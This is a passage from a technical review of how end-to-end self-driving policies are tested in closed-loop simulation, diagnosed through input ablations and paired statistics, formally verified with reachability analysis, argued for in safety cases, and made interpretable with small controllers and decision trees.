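| AutoVLA | no | 89.2 | 0.185 | 0.280 | 13.6 |
| DrivoR | no | 90.1 | 0.349 | 0.322 | 24.4 |
| WA-JEPA | no | 91.7 | 0.331 | 0.461 | 36.2 |
| openpilot | no | 80.5 | 0.377 | 0.182 | 11.2 |
| py123d_garage | yes | 88.6 | 0.774 | 0.457 | 55.2 |
| Lao Siji | yes | 88.7 | 0.907 | 0.460 | 49.4 |

The NAVSIM and AlpaSim rankings disagree, mostly because two of the policies had trained in AlpaSim. The three that had not, AutoVLA, DrivoR and WA-JEPA, rank in the same order on NAVSIM, HUGSIM and Odyssey, though rankings of only three policies can easily match by chance. Gao and colleagues selected their final policy on the same 433 AlpaSim scenes used to score it, so its score of 0.907 is probably somewhat inflated.

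### Failures that come from the simulator

The policies without AlpaSim training failed at least half of the 433 scenes. Gao and colleagues point out that these results reflect the policies' unfamiliarity with the simulator as much as their driving. An engineer who sees a crash in the simulator should first give the policy images rendered from the positions where the real car drove. If the policy's plans for these images differ from its plans for the real ones, the rendering may have caused the crash.

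A correct repair can also score poorly in replayed traffic. Gao and colleagues made the car stop exactly where the human driver had and wait exactly as long, and found no measurable gain. One reason is that a vehicle repeating its recorded path hits the car from behind if the car stops on time but sets off slightly late. The scoring also doesn't account for traffic lights, so this benchmark couldn't confirm a repair for "brake when stationary" at red lights.

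Other failures come from the controller that turns the plan into steering and braking. When Gao and colleagues passed Lao Siji's plan straight to AlpaSim's controller, the car spun in 32 scenes. The plan required harder braking than the car could manage, and the controller steered instead. The car never spun when a rule-based layer set the speed. No probe or saliency map on the policy would have found this cause. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) addresses a milder form of the problem, in which a plan scores well in open loop but the controller has trouble following its waypoints. Smoothing the waypoints was enough to win the HUGSIM challenge.

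### Agreement with real driving

The most precise figure on agreement comes from comparing two simulations. Cao and colleagues scored 83 planners in both pseudo-simulation and the closed-loop simulator nuPlan, and the pseudo-simulation scores explained 80% of the variance in the nuPlan scores. The best single-stage score explained 70%, and displacement error explained almost none. But all 83 planners received the true positions of objects, so the comparison doesn't test whether rendered images affect a camera-based policy as real ones do.

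*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) replaces only AlpaSim's renderer, which produces the images, with a generative video model and keeps the traffic, physics and starting positions fixed. This isolates the renderer's effect on a policy but doesn't compare either renderer with the real world. *Cam2Sim* (2026) compares a research car's real drive with a reconstruction of it in simulation, but the comparison is preliminary and covers one 450-metre residential street in Munich.

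*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), which adapts published planners to real vehicles, warns that improvements can reverse when the connection between planner and vehicle changes. A repair that works in simulation is therefore a good candidate for closed-course testing. Researchers have rarely tested a diagnosis in a real car, as Kenny and colleagues did when they removed the traffic cone.

### From a suspected cause to a test

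Testing the diagnosis "brake when stationary" takes four steps:

1. **State the cause and what it predicts.** If the policy brakes because its speed input is zero, it should stay at a green light when it receives its true speed but set off when it receives a false speed of 2 m/s.
2. **Build scenarios that vary only this cause.** The junction, traffic, weather and timing of the light stay the same, and only the speed input differs.
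3. **Run the original and the repaired policy on the same scenarios with the same random seeds.**
4. **Look for new failures elsewhere.** A policy that no longer brakes when stationary may creep through red lights.

Steps 2 and 3 give four failure rates. Suppose the original policy fails to set off in 40% of runs with its true speed and 5% with the false one, while the repaired policy fails in 8% with the true speed and 5% with the false one. The effect of the speed input has shrunk from 35 percentage points to 3, which supports the diagnosis. If the original had failed in 40% of runs with either speed, the repair might still have worked, but the zero speed would not have been the cause. Extra training can improve a policy for unrelated reasons, so the engineer should also retrain a copy for just as long without the targeted change.

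PlanT 2.0 shows how the second step works. Gerstenecker and colleagues first edited the planner's object list around a construction site and looked at the planned path. The planner swerved even when the site was in another lane, and it stopped avoiding the site when they removed the traffic cones but left the large warning sign in place. They concluded that it reacted to the cones rather than to the blocked lane.

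*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026), by the same researchers, then tested this diagnosis in closed loop. Its benchmark has 100 pairs of short CARLA routes. The routes in each pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains a single change, such as an unfamiliar obstacle. Removing the cones reduced PlanT 2.0's combined score, the harmonic mean of driving score and success rate, from 100 to 0. PlanT 2.0 also swerved around a mailbox on the centre line that wasn't in its way. Removing the warning sign reduced the score of TransFuser++, which uses a camera and lidar, from 33 to 0, so it relied on a different cue for the same manoeuvre.

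The success rate of seven learned policies dropped by 22.8% on average. A rule-based driver with full information succeeded on 95% of the changed routes, which shows that the routes were drivable. The results for individual scenario types are less certain because the 100 pairs cover 17 types, or about six pairs per type.

Engineers need to watch the failed runs as well as count them, because a lower score may not have the obvious cause. When the researchers covered stop signs with snow or stickers, SimLingo's stop-sign violations rose from 6% to 33% of scenarios. SimLingo still recognised the signs but stopped too far from the line, which CARLA counted as a violation.

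Gao and colleagues illustrate the third and fourth steps with openpilot, a camera-based policy. They sorted its failures in AlpaSim by cause and found 132 scenes in which it left the road or its route and 38 in which it hit something in front. They therefore trained it to correct its path from positions it had reached itself, without teaching it to brake. In the final policy, path failures fell to 16 scenes, while front collisions remained at 15, their level before the closed-loop training. Removing the correction examples lowered the score by 0.117 (95% interval 0.089 to 0.145). Switching off the rule that limits speed behind other vehicles raised front collisions from 15 to 76 scenes, which shows that the rule prevented most of them, not the new training.

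An overall score can hide a new failure. UniAD's occupancy correction reduces collisions with other road users, but Li and colleagues found that it raises the kerb collision rate from 1.72% to 7.83%. Counting each type of failure separately reveals such trade-offs, including the drop in GTRS's progress when Motzkus and Bernhard switched off three of its features.

### Taking away DriveInsight's inputs

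*Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses closed-loop driving to find out which inputs a policy depends on. The policy, DriveInsight, combines four cameras and lidar into bird's-eye-view features. Its planner also receives the map, obstacles, stop signs and traffic lights directly from CARLA, so the policy isn't purely end-to-end. For navigation, it gets a command, a distant target point and a dense line of route points. The researchers set one input at a time to zero and let the car drive.

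| Input set to zero | Driving score | Route completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.30 | 99.26% |
| Route points | 20.64 | 29.03% |
| Target point | 32.64 | 47.47% |
| Traffic lights | 49.74 | 81.60% |
| Bird's-eye-view features | 51.66 | 80.82% |
| Current speed | 88.61 | 93.36% |
| Earlier speeds | 93.92 | 99.59% |
| Map | 94.55 | 99.78% |
| Obstacles | 94.86 | 98.43% |
| Stop signs | 94.91 | 99.25% |
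| Command | 96.61 | 99.11% |

The large drops are convincing evidence that the policy takes the state of the traffic lights from the simulator's list instead of from the images. A second test supports this. When the researchers changed a green light to red in that list, the car braked before the stop line.

The small drops do not establish the researchers' conclusion that the map, command, stop signs and obstacles are insignificant for planning, because the bird's-eye-view features also contain obstacles and road layout. To test whether planning depends on obstacles, the researchers would have to remove the obstacle list and the matching part of the bird's-eye-view features together, as in the two-cue example.

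The differences are also small for the number of routes. The score with no inputs removed matches the policy's result on a set of 32 routes, so the ablation probably used those. One collision with a vehicle on one route multiplies that route's score by 0.60 and lowers the average by 1.25 points. Removing the map, obstacles or stop signs changed the score by less than that, and removing the command raised it by about that much. The table gives no intervals or repeated runs.

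Setting an input to zero can also give the policy false information instead of removing information. A speed of zero means that the car is standing still, and when the researchers fixed the speed input at zero, the car crept forward as if just setting off. They had masked some inputs at random during training, which should have made missing values less unusual for the policy. The results for the two navigation inputs, the route and the target point, show why it helps to edit inputs as well as remove them. Setting either one to zero ruined the driving, but changing only one barely redirected the car. Changing both redirected it, even towards the edge of the road.

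The study identifies what DriveInsight needs in order to drive. It covers only the second step of the procedure, because it doesn't diagnose a particular failure or test a repair.

### How many runs a conclusion needs

Suppose the repaired policy completes 300 independent runs without a collision. If its true collision rate is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^{300}$. The highest rate that would still produce a clean record at least 5% of the time satisfies

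$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01 .$$

After 300 runs without a collision, the policy's collision rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. The upper limit after $n$ collision-free runs is roughly $3/n$, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 such runs. This formula assumes that the runs are independent. Ten repeats of 30 scenarios provide less evidence than 300 different scenarios, because a policy that passes a scenario once will probably pass it again.

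Comparing two versions takes more runs. To detect a fall in the collision rate from $p_1$ to $p_2$ with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

runs. For a fall from 8% to 4%, this gives $7.85 \times 0.112 / 0.0016 \approx 550$ runs per version, or 1,100 altogether.

Bench2Drive has only 220 routes. For two policies that each succeed on about 70% of them, the 95% interval for the difference in success rate is roughly ±9 percentage points, ignoring the fact that both policies drive the same routes. By this estimate, HiP-AD's success rate of 69.1% is not distinguishable from SimLingo's 67.3%.

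Running both versions on the same scenarios reduces the number, because scenarios in which both crash or both succeed drop out of the comparison. Let $b$ be the share of scenarios in which only the original crashes and $c$ the share in which only the repaired version does. The number of pairs needed is about

$$n = \frac{7.85\,(b + c)}{(b - c)^2}.$$

| What the repair does | $b$ | $c$ | Pairs needed |
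|---|---|---|---|
| Prevents half the crashes, causes none | 4% | 0% | 196 |
| Prevents more, but causes some new ones | 5% | 1% | 294 |
| Crashes of the two versions are unrelated | 7.7% | 3.7% | 557 |

All three rows describe a fall from 8% to 4%. In the first, the engineer should expect about eight scenarios in which only the original crashes. Even six would be significant if there were none in which only the modified version crashes, since the probability of six differences all going the same way by chance is $2 \times 0.5^6 \approx 3\%$. In the last row, pairing does not reduce the sample size needed.

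Two runs with the same seed stay alike only until the policies act differently. If one car brakes a second earlier, reactive traffic responds differently, and after a few minutes the runs may have little in common. Pairing therefore works best in short scenarios that begin just before the suspected failure.

Repairs that involve retraining add another source of variation. Gerstenecker and colleagues trained PlanT 2.0 three times with different seeds, and its success rate on Bench2Drive had a standard deviation of 3.3 points. One retrained policy could easily beat the original by that much through luck. To account for this variation, Gao and colleagues treat a difference in their AlpaSim score as real only if it exceeds 0.020 with three training runs or 0.034 with one.

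### Searching for failures

Most random scenarios are easy, so they contribute little to the comparison. An engineer can instead use a program to adjust a scenario, for example by moving a pedestrian closer or making the car ahead brake harder, until the policy nearly crashes. If the original policy fails in 60% of such scenarios and the repaired version in 30%, about 40 runs per version are enough to detect the difference.

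The 60% is not the policy's crash rate on the road. If situations like these make up 1% of normal driving, they add 0.6 percentage points to that rate. More generally, if the program draws scenarios $x_i$ with a known probability $q(x_i)$ and they occur in traffic with probability $p(x_i)$, the engineer can correct the estimate by weighting each result:

$$\hat{r} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)},$$

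where $f(x_i)$ is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. This works only if the search can reach every kind of scenario in which the policy might crash. A program that simply climbs towards the nearest crash has no known $q$, so its results show that a failure exists but not how common it is. The probabilities $p(x_i)$ are also hard to estimate for rare events.

Searching for crashes also biases the comparison between the original and repaired policies. Suppose a policy crashes at random in 8% of runs, and an engineer collects 50 crashes and reruns those scenarios with a "repair" that does nothing. With fresh seeds, only about four of the 50 will crash again, so the useless repair appears to have prevented 46 crashes. The engineer can avoid this error by rerunning the original policy with the same fresh seeds. But a search aimed at the original policy finds that policy's weak points, and the repaired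 policy may have different ones. Of these tests, only a second search, aimed at the repaired policy, looks for those directly.

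## Formal proofs and safety cases

Simulation tests a finite number of scenarios, so a policy can still crash in a scenario between two it passed. A formal proof covers every input in a set, including untested ones, if an engineer can define the set mathematically.

For a car that steers by camera, the proof concerns a loop,

$$s_{t+1} = f\big(s_t,\; C(P(s_t))\big),$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$ (for example, the car's position and heading), $P$ the camera, $C$ the network and $f$ the equations of motion. The proof states that if the car starts anywhere in a set $S_0$, then $s_t$ stays in a chosen safe set at every step up to $T$.

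### Following every possible path

Reachability analysis is the usual way to prove such a statement:

1. Divide the possible states into small cells.
2. For each cell, compute the lowest and highest steering command the network could give from anywhere in it.
3. Use the equations of motion to find a box that contains every state the car could reach one step later.
4. Mark all the cells that this box overlaps, and repeat the calculation from those cells.
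5. If no unsafe cell is ever marked, the car is safe from that start.

Suppose a vehicle moves at 5 m/s, has 5 metres between its axles, and is 2.0 to 2.2 metres from the centre line. It points 1.0 to 1.5 degrees away from the line, and the network steers back by 1 to 3 degrees. One second later, the box of possible positions and headings spans 2.09 to 2.33 metres and −2.0 to 0.5 degrees. The range of headings has grown fivefold, partly because the calculation pairs the weakest steering with the largest heading angle, even if the network never combines them.

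Step 2 loosens the bounds further. If two neurons both carry the same value between 0 and 1 and a third subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0, but simple range arithmetic gives a range of −1 to 1. Methods such as CROWN track how values depend on each other, which gives tighter bounds but takes longer.

The boxes may be too large but never too small, so a proof of safety is valid. If the proof fails, the car may be unsafe, or the boxes may only have been too large.

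### Which images count as realistic

It is easy to write down a range of positions and headings, but *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that there is no established method for modelling the set of all images a camera might take on a road.

Many proofs let every pixel of one photograph vary by a small amount. This covers sensor noise but not the change from day to night. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) points out that a range wide enough to include a night-time image also includes images no camera could produce. Dividing the images into cells doesn't work either, because there are too many cells. Even for an image of 8 × 16 pixels, splitting each pixel's brightness into just two ranges gives $2^{128}$ cells, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$.

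### Replacing the camera with a generator

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) avoided the problem for an aircraft that taxis along a runway. They trained an image generator on 10,000 pictures from a flight simulator. The generator takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that account for other variation, such as how much of a centre-line dash is visible. The generator and controller together form one network with four inputs, all with known ranges.

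The controller is not an end-to-end policy. Its network estimates position and heading from the image, and a fixed formula computes the steering angle.

Katz and colleagues used 16,384 cells to prove that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it if its initial heading error is reasonably small. The result was inconclusive for an aircraft that starts near the edge and points outwards. They also proved that an aircraft starting within 10 degrees of straight reaches a region near the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there.

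The proof covers only images the generator can produce. The team measured what it leaves out by computing the distance from each training image to the nearest generated one. The distances were mostly small, but adversarial examples show that even small differences can change a network's output. A stronger proof would also cover every image within that distance of a generated one, but the team left this to future work.

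The generator also learned from only a 200-metre stretch of one runway. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) lists further simplifications that made the calculation feasible, such as shrinking 200 × 360 colour images to 8 × 16 greyscale ones.

### Replacing perception with a table of errors

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, removed both the camera and the network from the analysis. They studied TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that also estimates an aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway. From 11,108 labelled images, they counted how often it confused one range of positions or headings with another. These are the results for heading:

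| True heading | Estimate: straight | Estimate: left | Estimate: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

The team combined these percentages with simple rules for the controller and the aircraft's movement to build a Markov chain, which gives the probability of each next state from the current one. For example, the printed probabilities imply that an aircraft on the centre line and pointing straight has a 27% chance of wrongly turning right. If it does, it has a 3.7% chance of turning right again, which takes it past the 35-degree limit. This sequence alone has a probability of about 1%.

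The calculation therefore gives a probability of failure rather than a proof of safety. Its advantage is that it uses only the error table, so the size of the network doesn't matter.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also extracted rules that identify the network's likely mistakes from the activation values of a few neurons. One rule, with eight conditions, matched 755 of 5,554 images, and the network's estimate was wrong on all 755. Rejecting images that matched such rules removed 18% of the main dataset, raised heading accuracy from 70% to 76%, and lowered the calculated probability of failure.

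The analysis assumes that the images are representative and that errors are independent. Under these assumptions, the probability of ten rejected images in a row is about $0.179^{10}$, or 3 in 100 million. But if glare on wet tarmac causes one rejection, it will probably cause the next nine too.

TaxiNet's errors also depend on lighting. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) reports the network's results separately for bright and dark conditions. When the aircraft was centred and pointing straight ahead, the network classified it correctly in 964 bright images and misclassified it as centred but pointing to one side in 44. In dark images, the counts were 499 and 621.

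### From taxiways to roads

These methods carry over best to keeping a lane on an empty road, where position and heading again describe most of what matters. Traffic makes the calculation much larger because each additional vehicle adds at least four numbers to the state, namely two position coordinates, heading and speed. If each of these is divided into 128 intervals, one other vehicle increases the number of cells from 16,384 to about 4.4 trillion.

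An error table doesn't need those cells, but it does need an estimate to compare with the truth, and an end-to-end policy may output only a trajectory. An engineer could instead count how often the policy chooses each manoeuvre in each kind of situation, but would first have to list those kinds of situation.

*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied the generator approach to a small CARLA network that brakes for a stopped vehicle. Its generator has no random inputs, so the proof doesn't have to cover physically meaningless variation. Its bounds on the safety margin were 3.8 times narrower on average than those from a generator with random inputs.

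They also made a saliency map by covering patches of the image one at a time and measuring how much the braking changed, then trained the generator to be most accurate where it changed most. Even so, simulated drives with generated images differed from those with CARLA's images by 4.45% of the state range on average. The proof doesn't account for this difference, so it is convincing only when the proven margin is clearly larger than the difference.

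Ghalan and colleagues studied networks that are end-to-end, though small and limited to steering at a constant 20 mph. For each position on two CARLA roads, they took a clear image and one in fog, at night or in low sun, and blended them:

$$x(s) = x_{\text{clear}} + s\,(x_{\text{fog}} - x_{\text{clear}}), \qquad 0 \le s \le 1.$$

The single number $s$ replaces thousands of independent pixels. The verifier then bounds how far the steering can move from its clear-weather value for any $s$. With $e = 0.668$ metres of room on each side of the car, a wheelbase $L$, a speed $v$ and an error that lasts $T$ seconds, the largest acceptable error is

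$$\delta_{\text{tol}} = \frac{2Le}{v^2T^2},$$

which is 0.84 degrees for $T = 1.85$ seconds. The team compared this limit with the average steering deviation over a whole lap.

The verdict matched closed-loop driving in all six highway cases and four of six on the other road, excluding clear weather, where the deviation is zero by definition. In the remaining two, the car kept its lane but the verifier did not certify it, because fog or darkness that varied along the road could push the average over the limit. The highway agreement is partly due to the team choosing $T$ from laps on that highway.

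Ghalan and colleagues also claim to have found failures between the test cases. A network trained only in clear weather reached 0.69 of the limit in full fog but slightly exceeded the limit at $s = 0.41$. They say this explains why the car left its lane on every foggy lap. But those laps took place in full fog, where the criterion predicted that the car would stay in its lane, so the result at intermediate fog can't explain the failures. The same mismatch occurred in low sun.

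Averaging over the lap is a more likely cause. Steering 2 degrees off for three seconds without correction would move the car about 4 metres sideways, but would change the average over a lap of about 213 seconds by only 0.03 degrees. The certificate is a valid bound on the average, but it doesn't prove that the car stays in its lane.

The largest of these networks has about 102,000 neurons, far fewer than a current policy. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) instead trains controllers to be easier to verify. It tests them on lane following in simulation and on a physical vehicle. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* concludes that the public evidence for policies that plan in traffic still consists mainly of benchmark results.

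### Proofs stated over concepts

An engineer would rather prove that the car brakes for a red light than prove a statement about blended images, but the first proof requires a mathematical definition of "red light" in terms of the network's input or activations.

Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, compress driving-simulator images into a few numbers and divide the compressed space into regions by control action. A verifier can then check whether every image generated from the "left turn" region makes the network steer left. The regions are labelled only by action, so the network could pass this check even if it turns left for a bad reason.

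In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) define concepts more directly, though they tested an image classifier, not a driving policy. They translate the classifier's activations into those of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and measure how closely the result matches a phrase such as "wheels". An engineer can then check rules, such as that whenever the classifier predicts *truck*, the activations match "wheels" better than "ears". A rule for a driving policy might require a better match for "red light" than for "billboard" whenever the policy stops at a junction. But like a successful probe, a good match doesn't show that the policy used the concept.

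A concept bottleneck makes part of the proof easy. With the earlier braking rule, $b = \min(1, r + s)$, any red-light score $r$ of at least 0.9 guarantees at least 90% braking, whatever the stopped-car score $s$. Only data can show whether a real red light produces a score that high. With a classifier like CW-Net's, which missed 38% of nearby traffic lights, even a correct proof about the step from scores to braking would be of little use.

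### The safety case

Developers combine evidence in a safety case because no single proof or test shows that a car is safe enough for public roads. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. The main claim might be that a car is acceptably safe on certain city streets in daylight. This claim rests on narrower ones, such as that the car yields to pedestrians and that it stops safely if a camera fails. Each narrower claim needs its own evidence, such as closed-loop tests, track tests or a proof.

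Several standards shape these arguments. According to Ghalan and colleagues, ISO 26262 works best for components whose failures engineers can list, which is difficult for an end-to-end policy. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as a correctly built policy steering badly in low sun. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI components, and the 2023 edition of UL 4600 covers autonomous products as a whole.

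Regulators are adopting the same approach. On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle-regulation forum, WP.29, adopted what Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) calls the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. It consists of a UN Regulation for approving vehicles, which the vehicle-rules website GlobalAutoRegs lists as number 185, and a Global Technical Regulation, which countries can write into their own law. The EU has had separate approval rules for fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, since 2022.

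GlobalAutoRegs records that in March 2026 Japan's representative told WP.29 that the draft UN texts relied more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and on-road monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria. The Global Technical Regulation also calls for virtual, track and real-world testing, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

*UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026) describes the rules as technology-neutral and performance-based, so manufacturers can probably choose whether to use interpretability results as evidence.

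Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports that the draft Global Technical Regulation required vehicles to store safety-relevant performance data. Negotiators amended the recording specifications before the vote. A recording might show that the car braked two seconds late, but it doesn't explain why, for example by identifying a cue the car missed. To investigate the cause, engineers would need to rerun the policy with the original camera images, the ego status, the exact version of the network and any random seed.

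### Claims that interpretability can support

Suppose a safety case lists cyclists as a hazard. Interpretability can support some of the claims that follow, but not all of them:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The policy represents cyclists | A probe detects them in activations from unfamiliar streets |
| The policy uses this information | Changing those activations changes the trajectory as expected |
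| The policy brakes early enough | Closed-loop and track tests; interpretability can't show this |
| The list of hazards is complete | No interpretability method can show this |

Even the supported claims apply only to conditions like those tested. A probe trained in daylight provides little evidence about cyclists at night.

Interpretability is often more useful for refuting a claim than for proving one, because a single counterexample is enough to refute it. In CW-Net's test car, for example, the rule-based backup stopped for the cyclist, so a safety case that credited the planner with the stop would have been wrong.

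Finding no such fault is much weaker evidence, because the search covers only the labels, edits and features that someone examined. Formal proofs have a similar limit, since they apply only to the set of inputs the engineer defined. For example, Ghalan and colleagues had to leave out rain because CARLA renders it with random variation that a blend of two images can't represent.

Monitoring cars on the road can reveal hazards missing from the safety case. If a car brakes late for a ball rolling into the road, engineers can add the ball to the safety case and test whether the policy represents it and uses that representation.

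## What readability costs in driving performance

Building a policy to be readable could make it easier to check what the policy represents, but the policy may drive worse. Bellone, Sell and Soe (2025), in *Glass-Box Automated Driving*, argue that a completely readable policy is probably impractical on real roads, because decision trees and rules may not capture the fine distinctions that traffic requires. They recommend using readable models for high-level decisions, such as when to change lanes, and neural networks for perception. This brings back the weakness of modular designs, since the rules can't respond to anything the perception network leaves out.

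Bellone and colleagues want engineers to balance readability against performance instead of treating the two as opposites. Engineers can only do this if they know how much performance, if any, they lose by making a policy more readable, and the position paper contains no measurements.

### What to measure

Researchers measure explanation quality in three ways. To measure faithfulness, they change something, such as a written reason or an internal feature, and check whether the trajectory changes as the explanation implies. To measure agreement with labelled objects, they compare the highlighted part of an image with boxes around pedestrians, vehicles and traffic lights. They can also ask people to predict what the car will do, as in the studies of CW-Net.

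A method can do well on one measure and badly on another. ORION's written reasons, for example, would help a passenger predict what the car will do, although the meaning of the words had little effect on the planner.

Performance can mean the driving score, the number of infractions of each kind, or the computing delay. Alpamayo-R1, for example, takes 70 milliseconds per decision to write its reason, and a car at 20 m/s travels 1.4 metres in that time.

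A fair test compares two policies that differ only in readability, with the same training data, sensors and model size. Published rankings rarely allow this comparison. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025), in *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, list results from version 1.0 of the CARLA leaderboard, where InterFuser, which outputs a readable representation of the scene, has a driving score of 76.2. TCP, a policy without such an output, scored 58.6 when they trained it themselves. But InterFuser uses four cameras and lidar while TCP uses one camera, so the gap is not evidence that readability helps. Scores can also vary widely for the same design. TCP's developers reported 69, while another team's reproduction scored 48. Researchers therefore need to train both versions themselves, preferably several times.

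### Steering with 19 neurons

*Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2020) made the controller readable by making it very small. A convolutional network reduces the camera image to 32 features. The controller's 19 neurons, whose activity changes over time according to differential equations, turn those features into a steering command. The controller has 253 connections, so an engineer can draw its complete wiring on one page.

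Lechner and colleagues tested their small controller on lane keeping, which MIT CSAIL's *New deep learning models require fewer neurons* describes as steering left or right based on a view of the road. In an open-loop test, the controller's squared error was comparable to that of larger networks, according to a news report by Synced (2020). An LSTM, a common type of network with memory, had the best open-loop result but failed to drive properly under disturbances. Lechner and colleagues report that their controller was more robust, so readability does not seem to have reduced driving performance in this task.

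Synced also reports that the whole policy is 63 times smaller than a leading convolutional network. AIhub's *New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020) gives the policy's size as 75,000 trainable parameters, which would put the larger network at about 4.7 million. The researchers adapted that network from NVIDIA's 2016 steering network, which had about 250,000 parameters, so the readable policy is only about three times smaller than NVIDIA's original.

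Hasani told AIhub that the team could identify the role of every cell in any driving decision. That claim applies to the 19 control neurons, but nearly all the parameters are in the convolutional network, whose 32 features are unlabeled. An engineer might trace a wrong turn to one of these features and still not know what it responds to on the road.

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, tried to put numbers on the readability of small controllers like this one. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts the neuron's activity from the true state of the world, so each path through the tree is a rule. They then computed three scores:

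- how little a neuron's activity varies while one rule applies
- how much more one neuron reveals about a rule than the next-best neuron does
- how closely each neuron keeps to a single rule

In simple control tasks such as balancing a pendulum, only the second score was clearly associated with shorter and simpler rules, with rank correlations of 0.43 to 0.51. The other two scores had correlations between −0.15 and 0.16. A controller's measured readability can therefore depend heavily on which score is used.

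Lane-keeping performance doesn't establish how well a small controller would handle full urban driving, since a network that outputs only steering can't stop at a red light.

### Driving with decision trees

In *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2022), Paleja, Niu and colleagues replaced the neural network with a decision tree. Each branching point compares one input with a threshold, and each leaf computes the action from a short formula. For example, a tree might test whether the gap to the car ahead is below 15 metres and, if so, set the acceleration to 0.2 × (gap − 15). At a gap of 10 metres, the car would slow down at 1 m/s².

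Reinforcement learning usually adjusts a policy by following gradients, but a yes-or-no choice has no useful gradient. Paleja and colleagues therefore compute the action with the hard choice and update the tree with the gradient of a smooth approximation. This keeps the tree readable throughout training. An older method trains a smooth version and converts it into a readable tree at the end, which can make the policy drive much worse. In Paleja and colleagues' lane-keeping task, the conversion reduced the score from 465 to −43,526.

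The trees receive positions and speeds instead of camera images. The driving tasks were lane keeping and smoothing the flow of simulated traffic on a single-lane ring, a multi-lane ring and a figure-eight track. The table gives average rewards over five random seeds, with parameter counts in brackets.

| Task | Tree, two inputs per formula | Small network | Medium network | Large network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
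| Lane keeping | 458.5 (125) | 474.7 (127) | 467.9 (407) | 478.2 (69,377) |
| Single-lane ring | 121.9 (125) | 121.8 (151) | 121.8 (709) | 121.7 (77,569) |
| Multi-lane ring | 1,280.4 (205) | 646.4 (221) | 1,239.5 (3,266) | 1,011.9 (83,458) |
| Figure-eight | 1,088.6 (125) | 868.4 (103) | 1,077.7 (1,021) | 1,104.3 (73,473) |

Paleja and colleagues report that their trees beat neural networks by up to 33%. This figure comes from the multi-lane ring and compares the tree with the average of the three networks, one of which did very badly. The tree beat the best network there by 3%. In lane keeping, the tree scored 4% lower than the best network.

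In the lane-keeping results, the tree scored 476.6 when its formulas could use all 12 inputs. Limiting each formula to one input made the tree much easier to read but lowered its score to 437.6, a loss of 8%.

Paleja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*, asked 34 people to work out a policy's output from its parameters and inputs. Participants were faster and more accurate with a decision tree than with a neural network. This shows they could follow the tree's calculation at a single moment, which is easier than predicting how a car will behave in traffic over several seconds.

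The same study tested five trees on a simulated stretch of the I-94 motorway. The best tree, which had four leaves and two inputs per formula, earned a reward of 911 and made no unsafe lane changes in ten drives. A four-leaf tree with one input per formula earned 6% less but made 30 unsafe lane changes. A neural network of about the same size as the best tree earned 907 and made 13 unsafe lane changes.

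None of these tasks includes pedestrians or traffic lights. Camera images would also be a problem for the tree, because a rule about the brightness of one pixel is easy to read but useless for driving. The tree would need a perception network to process the images first, and that network would be as hard to interpret as the one that feeds the 19 neurons.

### Making feature maps differ

Mirzaie and Rosenhahn kept TCP's full-sized network and changed how it learns. TCP takes one front-camera image, plans both a trajectory and direct control commands, and blends the two. The new training loss encourages its feature maps to respond to different parts of the image. If $m_{ij}^l$ is the activation of map $l$ at location $(i, j)$ and $\bar{f}_l$ the map's average activation, then

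$$\hat{s}_{ij}^{\,l} = \frac{\exp(m_{ij}^l)}{\sum_{i',j'} \exp(m_{i'j'}^l)} \cdot \frac{\bar{f}_l}{\max_c \bar{f}_c}, \qquad L_{\text{div}} = -\sum_{i,j} \max_l\, \hat{s}_{ij}^{\,l} .$$

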